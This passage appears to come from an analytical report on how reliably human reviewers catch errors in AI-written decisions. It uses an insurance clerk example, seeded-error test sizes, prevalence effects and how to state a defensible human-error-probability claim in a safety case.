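Omissions may be even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI-drafted legal documents, argues that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a database but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Only four of the 18 drafts contained errors, which is too few to compare types of error, according to the count in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated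 Responses*.

AI output also goes wrong in many ways, which probably raises the miss rate. If the clerk's AI is wrong once in a thousand decisions and its errors fall into ten equally common types, each type turns up once in 10,000 decisions. Players of the airport phone game missed most of the rarest kinds of item. The clerk may do better, because a wrong date contradicts the claim file even if the clerk has never seen that kind of mistake.

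Plausible wording probably raises the miss rate too, although *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent text makes people defer more. The review does describe an experiment on deference by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. The suggestions were only categories, with no persuasive text, and errors were common, so neither fluency nor rarity explains the drop in accuracy.

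Letting reviewers set their own pace could raise or lower the miss rate. The vigilance decrement should be weaker because errors stay on the page, but reviewers can also speed up as the AI improves, as Lijo's model predicts.

A lack of feedback probably lowers the miss rate compared with experiments that gave feedback after every item, but it may help the clerk less than it helped the volunteers. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* says that feedback determines the direction of the prevalence effect when people don't already know how common targets are, and a clerk who has heard that the AI is 99.9% accurate does know. Caruso and colleagues also cite research by Cox and others in which minor differences in instructions had a major effect on search when people received no feedback, so a sentence about accuracy in the clerk's training could have a large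 effect.

A miss rate of 0.3 looks too low for errors that a reviewer must reason out and may be too high for obvious ones. Programmers and the doctors Biro studied missed more than half of the errors, whereas people who corrected speech-recognition notes left only about an eighth uncorrected. The kind of error seems to matter at least as much as how rare it is, so an analyst should treat 0.3 as a rough central value in a very wide range.

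### An illustration with 100,000 outputs

Suppose an AI produces 100,000 outputs a year and one in a thousand is wrong. The error rates and human error probabilities (HEPs) below are assumptions, and the numbers of errors that escape review are calculated from them.

| AI and reviewers | AI errors | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, HEP of 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| One reviewer, HEP of 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
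| Two reviewers, HEP of 0.3 each, independent | 100 | 9 |
| Two reviewers, HEP of 0.3 each, high dependence | 100 | about 20 |
| AI ten times better, one reviewer, HEP still 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| AI ten times better, one reviewer, HEP now 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| AI ten times better, no reviewer | 10 | 10 |

If the insurer can tolerate ten escaped errors a year, one clerk looks more than sufficient at an HEP of 0.01, but at an HEP of 0.3, 30 errors escape, three times the limit. Adding a second clerk reduces that to nine, but only if the two clerks' misses are independent. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, about 20 escape. Some dependence is likely even between clerks who never meet, because people who work with a similar low base rate can make correlated errors, as Epping and colleagues point out.

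A better AI would help the insurer more than a second clerk would. If the HEP stayed at 0.3, a tenfold improvement in the AI would cut missed errors from 30 to three. If rarity raises the HEP to 0.5, missed errors fall to five, a sixfold gain. The 0.5 is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since the ideal-observer rule predicts an HEP of almost 0.6 for the clerk, with a d′ of 3.1, at one error in 10,000.

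The number of errors the reviewer catches falls much faster than the HEP rises. In about 2,000 hours of work a year, the clerk catches 70 errors with the original AI, or one every 29 hours, but only five with the better AI, or one every 400 hours. If the AI improved tenfold again and the HEP rose to 0.7, the clerk would catch one error in about three years, or some 6,700 hours of review. With the better AI, the insurer could already leave the clerk out of its safety argument and still stay within its limit, since the AI alone makes only ten errors a year at one in 10,000.

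The insurer would first have to know that the AI was that good. Lijo calculates how many drafts an auditor must check without finding an error before concluding that review is unnecessary. The auditor would have to check about 30,000 to show with 95% confidence that at most one draft in 10,000 is wrong.

A reviewer who catches few isolated errors may still help reveal a wider failure. Suppose an update makes the AI wrong once in a hundred decisions, so that the clerk meets four errors a day. Even with an HEP of 0.7, the clerk would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one within three days, if each catch were independent. But people might not recognise that one objection as a sign of a wider failure. A safety argument should claim this benefit separately, because it depends on someone watching for a rise in objections.

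### How many known errors a test needs

An employer can measure an HEP by adding seeded errors, which are known mistakes, to the work and counting how many the reviewer misses. If the true HEP is h, the chance of catching all n seeded errors is (1 − h)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the HEP is no higher than h, the employer needs that chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

To support a claim that the HEP is at most 0.1, a reviewer must therefore catch 29 seeded errors without missing any. The number rises to 299 for an HEP of at most 0.01 and to 2,995 for an HEP of at most 0.001.

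Engineers already use the smallest of these tests. Generazio explains in *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* that inspectors looking for flaws in metal parts can demonstrate 90% detection with 95% confidence by finding 29 flaws out of 29. If the test has about 61 flaws, they can miss two and still meet that standard. NASA also requires evidence that detection improves as flaws get larger.

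Even a good reviewer, with a true HEP of 0.05, has only a 23% chance of passing this test by catching all 29 errors. A more modest claim is easier to support. If a reviewer misses no more than ten of 30 seeded errors, the employer can be 95% confident that the HEP is at most 0.5. A reviewer whose true HEP is 0.3 has a 73% chance of missing ten or fewer.

Generazio also warns that inspectors can reach the detection target while making more false calls. A clerk who objected to every decision would get a perfect detection score, so the employer also needs to count mistaken objections.

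Each seeded error should also be different. AFGROW, a website on crack growth in aircraft, explains that repeated inspections of one crack show nothing about how detection varies between cracks. Biro's study has the same limitation, because its 20 doctors made 80 judgements of only four faulty drafts.

### Seeding slowly

An insurer that wanted a quick test might seed 29 errors into 1,000 decisions, or two and a half days of the clerk's work. This would raise the prevalence of errors from 0.1% to nearly 3%. If the clerk adjusted to the new rate as an ideal observer would, the miss rate would fall from 30% to about 5%, and the chance of passing the test would rise from one in 31,000 to roughly 21%. An insurer that tested several clerks this way could easily certify one who normally misses 30% of errors.

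The insurer could instead seed slowly, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Adding one error per 2,000 decisions would raise the error rate only from 0.1% to 0.15%.

| HEP to demonstrate | Seeded errors, none missed | Decisions needed | One clerk's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 58,000 | 7 months |
| 0.01 | 299 | 598,000 | 6 years |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 5,990,000 | 60 years |

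Even this is slightly too favorable to the clerk, because the ideal-observer rule predicts a miss rate of about 26% at 0.15% prevalence instead of 30%. Sixty clerks could complete the largest test in a year, but the result would describe the average clerk, and people vary widely in how well they find rare targets.

Testing also gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong once in 10,000 decisions, seeding at half the natural rate would mean one seeded error per 20,000 decisions, and the 29-error test would take nearly six years of one clerk's time. The insurer would probably have replaced the AI before the test ended. Almost nobody will be able to demonstrate an HEP of 0.01 for one reviewer under realistic conditions, so a safety argument that relies on such a figure should arouse suspicion.

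Slow seeding takes some administration. Evans and colleagues suggest that a routine version could help hospitals audit their readers, but they had to block their planted cases from any official interpretation. An insurer would have to keep any seeded error that the clerk approved from reaching a customer. It should also space the errors irregularly, because a clerk who has just caught one may look harder at the next few decisions, and the formula assumes that each result is independent of the last.

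### Realistic errors, counted by type

Seeded errors can easily be too obvious. Lijo seeded financial briefs with wrong figures for an AI reviewer to check. The reviewer caught 89% of the errors that replaced the right figure with another company's, which left the same number in the brief twice. It caught only 44% to 67% of each other kind. The AI drafter made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo couldn't test whether the seeded errors were easier to catch than natural ones.

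Omissions are especially hard to fake. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If the fact survives, there is no omission for a clerk to miss, and if the note reads awkwardly, the omission is too easy to spot. Fox and colleagues also compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. An insurer should therefore check its supposedly correct decisions before using them to count false alarms.

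The best seeded errors are probably the AI's own past mistakes, including some that reviewers approved and an auditor found later. Using only mistakes that reviewers caught would make the test too easy.

Separate miss rates for each type of error matter because the overall rate can change while the reviewer stays the same. Suppose 80 of the AI's 100 errors are obvious and the clerk misses 10% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and the clerk misses 90%. The overall miss rate is 26%. A new model then makes 90% fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones. The clerk is as careful as before, but now misses about 19 of the remaining 28 errors, or 67%. Dissanayake and colleagues, whose silent defects varied greatly in difficulty, caution that their overall figure is specific to the defects they chose.

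An AI judge used as a second reviewer also needs separate figures for added or altered facts and for missing facts. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes, with each pair containing a correct note and a copy with one error. The judges gave the flawed copy a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

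*From Process to Evidence* raises the more basic objection that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, because it is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a population. This is a good reason for a lawyer not to defend a bad filing by citing a low human error probability. But an insurer wants to know how many wrong decisions get through in a year, and a miss rate over a stream of similar decisions is the right measure of that.

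### The case for a cautious generic value

All this testing is expensive, so an insurer could reasonably choose a pessimistic HEP instead. Other fields also use standard values in place of some testing. NASA publishes standard flaw sizes that it expects most trained and certified inspectors to detect at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, so that engineers needn't test every inspector. ONR allows a company to use generic values for tasks performed in many places, such as changing a glove on a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, if the company can justify them. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, when reviewers' success at correcting flagged errors falls from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions within reach of the AI-only approach drops from 21 to 17, so the broad result doesn't depend on an exact HEP.

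A generic value is enough when the decision would be the same at any plausible HEP. In the illustration, the insurer with the better AI stays within its limit even if the clerk catches nothing, so seven months of seeding would add little useful information. With the original AI, a generic HEP of 0.5 gives 50 escapes, which is too many, so the insurer can conclude straight away that it needs a better AI or another safeguard.

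A company that needs the reviewer's help to meet its limit has to choose an HEP that is both cautious and useful, but the evidence doesn't support any such value for AI review in general. An HEP of 0.1 is too low to be cautious, and even 0.5 would have been too generous to the programmers who checked the Conflicts task, since 11 of 12 left its defect in place. The only value that is safe for every type of error is 1, which gives the reviewer no credit.

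NASA's standard sizes work because each applies to a particular inspection method and a flaw of a known size. Nobody has an equivalent scale for how hard an AI's error is to notice. ONR also warns against using pessimistic values to avoid analysing a task, partly because a company may then use the numbers to justify poorer design. An analyst who used a generic human error probability of 0.5 instead of studying the clerk's task wouldn't learn that the policy document takes four minutes to open.

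### What a defensible claim states

A claim about a reviewer should say what the person does, how the company tested it and when the result stops applying. For the clerk, it might look like this:

| The claim covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | One clerk approves or rejects AI-written claim decisions, with the policy and claim file on screen, at up to 400 a day |
| Error types and HEPs | Wrong amounts: at most 0.1 (no misses in 29 seeded errors). Wrong policy clauses: at most 0.5 (ten misses in 30). Missing facts: 1 (untested) |
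| Prevalence | About 0.15% of decisions, including seeded errors |
| Session length | Up to two hours between breaks, in an eight-hour day |
| Feedback | A monthly list of missed seeded errors, and nothing about other approvals |
| Dependence | The clerk sees the AI's decision before forming a view, and the company takes no credit for a second clerk |
| Conditions that void it | A new model, a higher quota, a different screen layout, an error rate well outside the tested range, or signs that clerks recognise the seeded errors |

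The claim should also include the number of correct decisions the clerk rejected. The overall HEP depends on the mix of errors. If 50 of the AI's 100 errors are wrong amounts, 30 are wrong clauses and 20 are missing facts, the limits in the table allow the clerk to miss 5, 15 and 20 of them, or 40 in total. The company can therefore claim an overall HEP of 0.4, even though the clerk caught every wrong amount in the test.

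The conditions that void the claim are the easiest to neglect, because the people who change the AI or raise the quota may never have read the safety argument. ONR considers it good practice to list every human action that a safety case relies on, so that engineers can see which ones a proposed change would affect. An insurer could keep a similar list and, whenever it installs a new model, set the clerk's HEP back to 1 until it has tested the clerk again.
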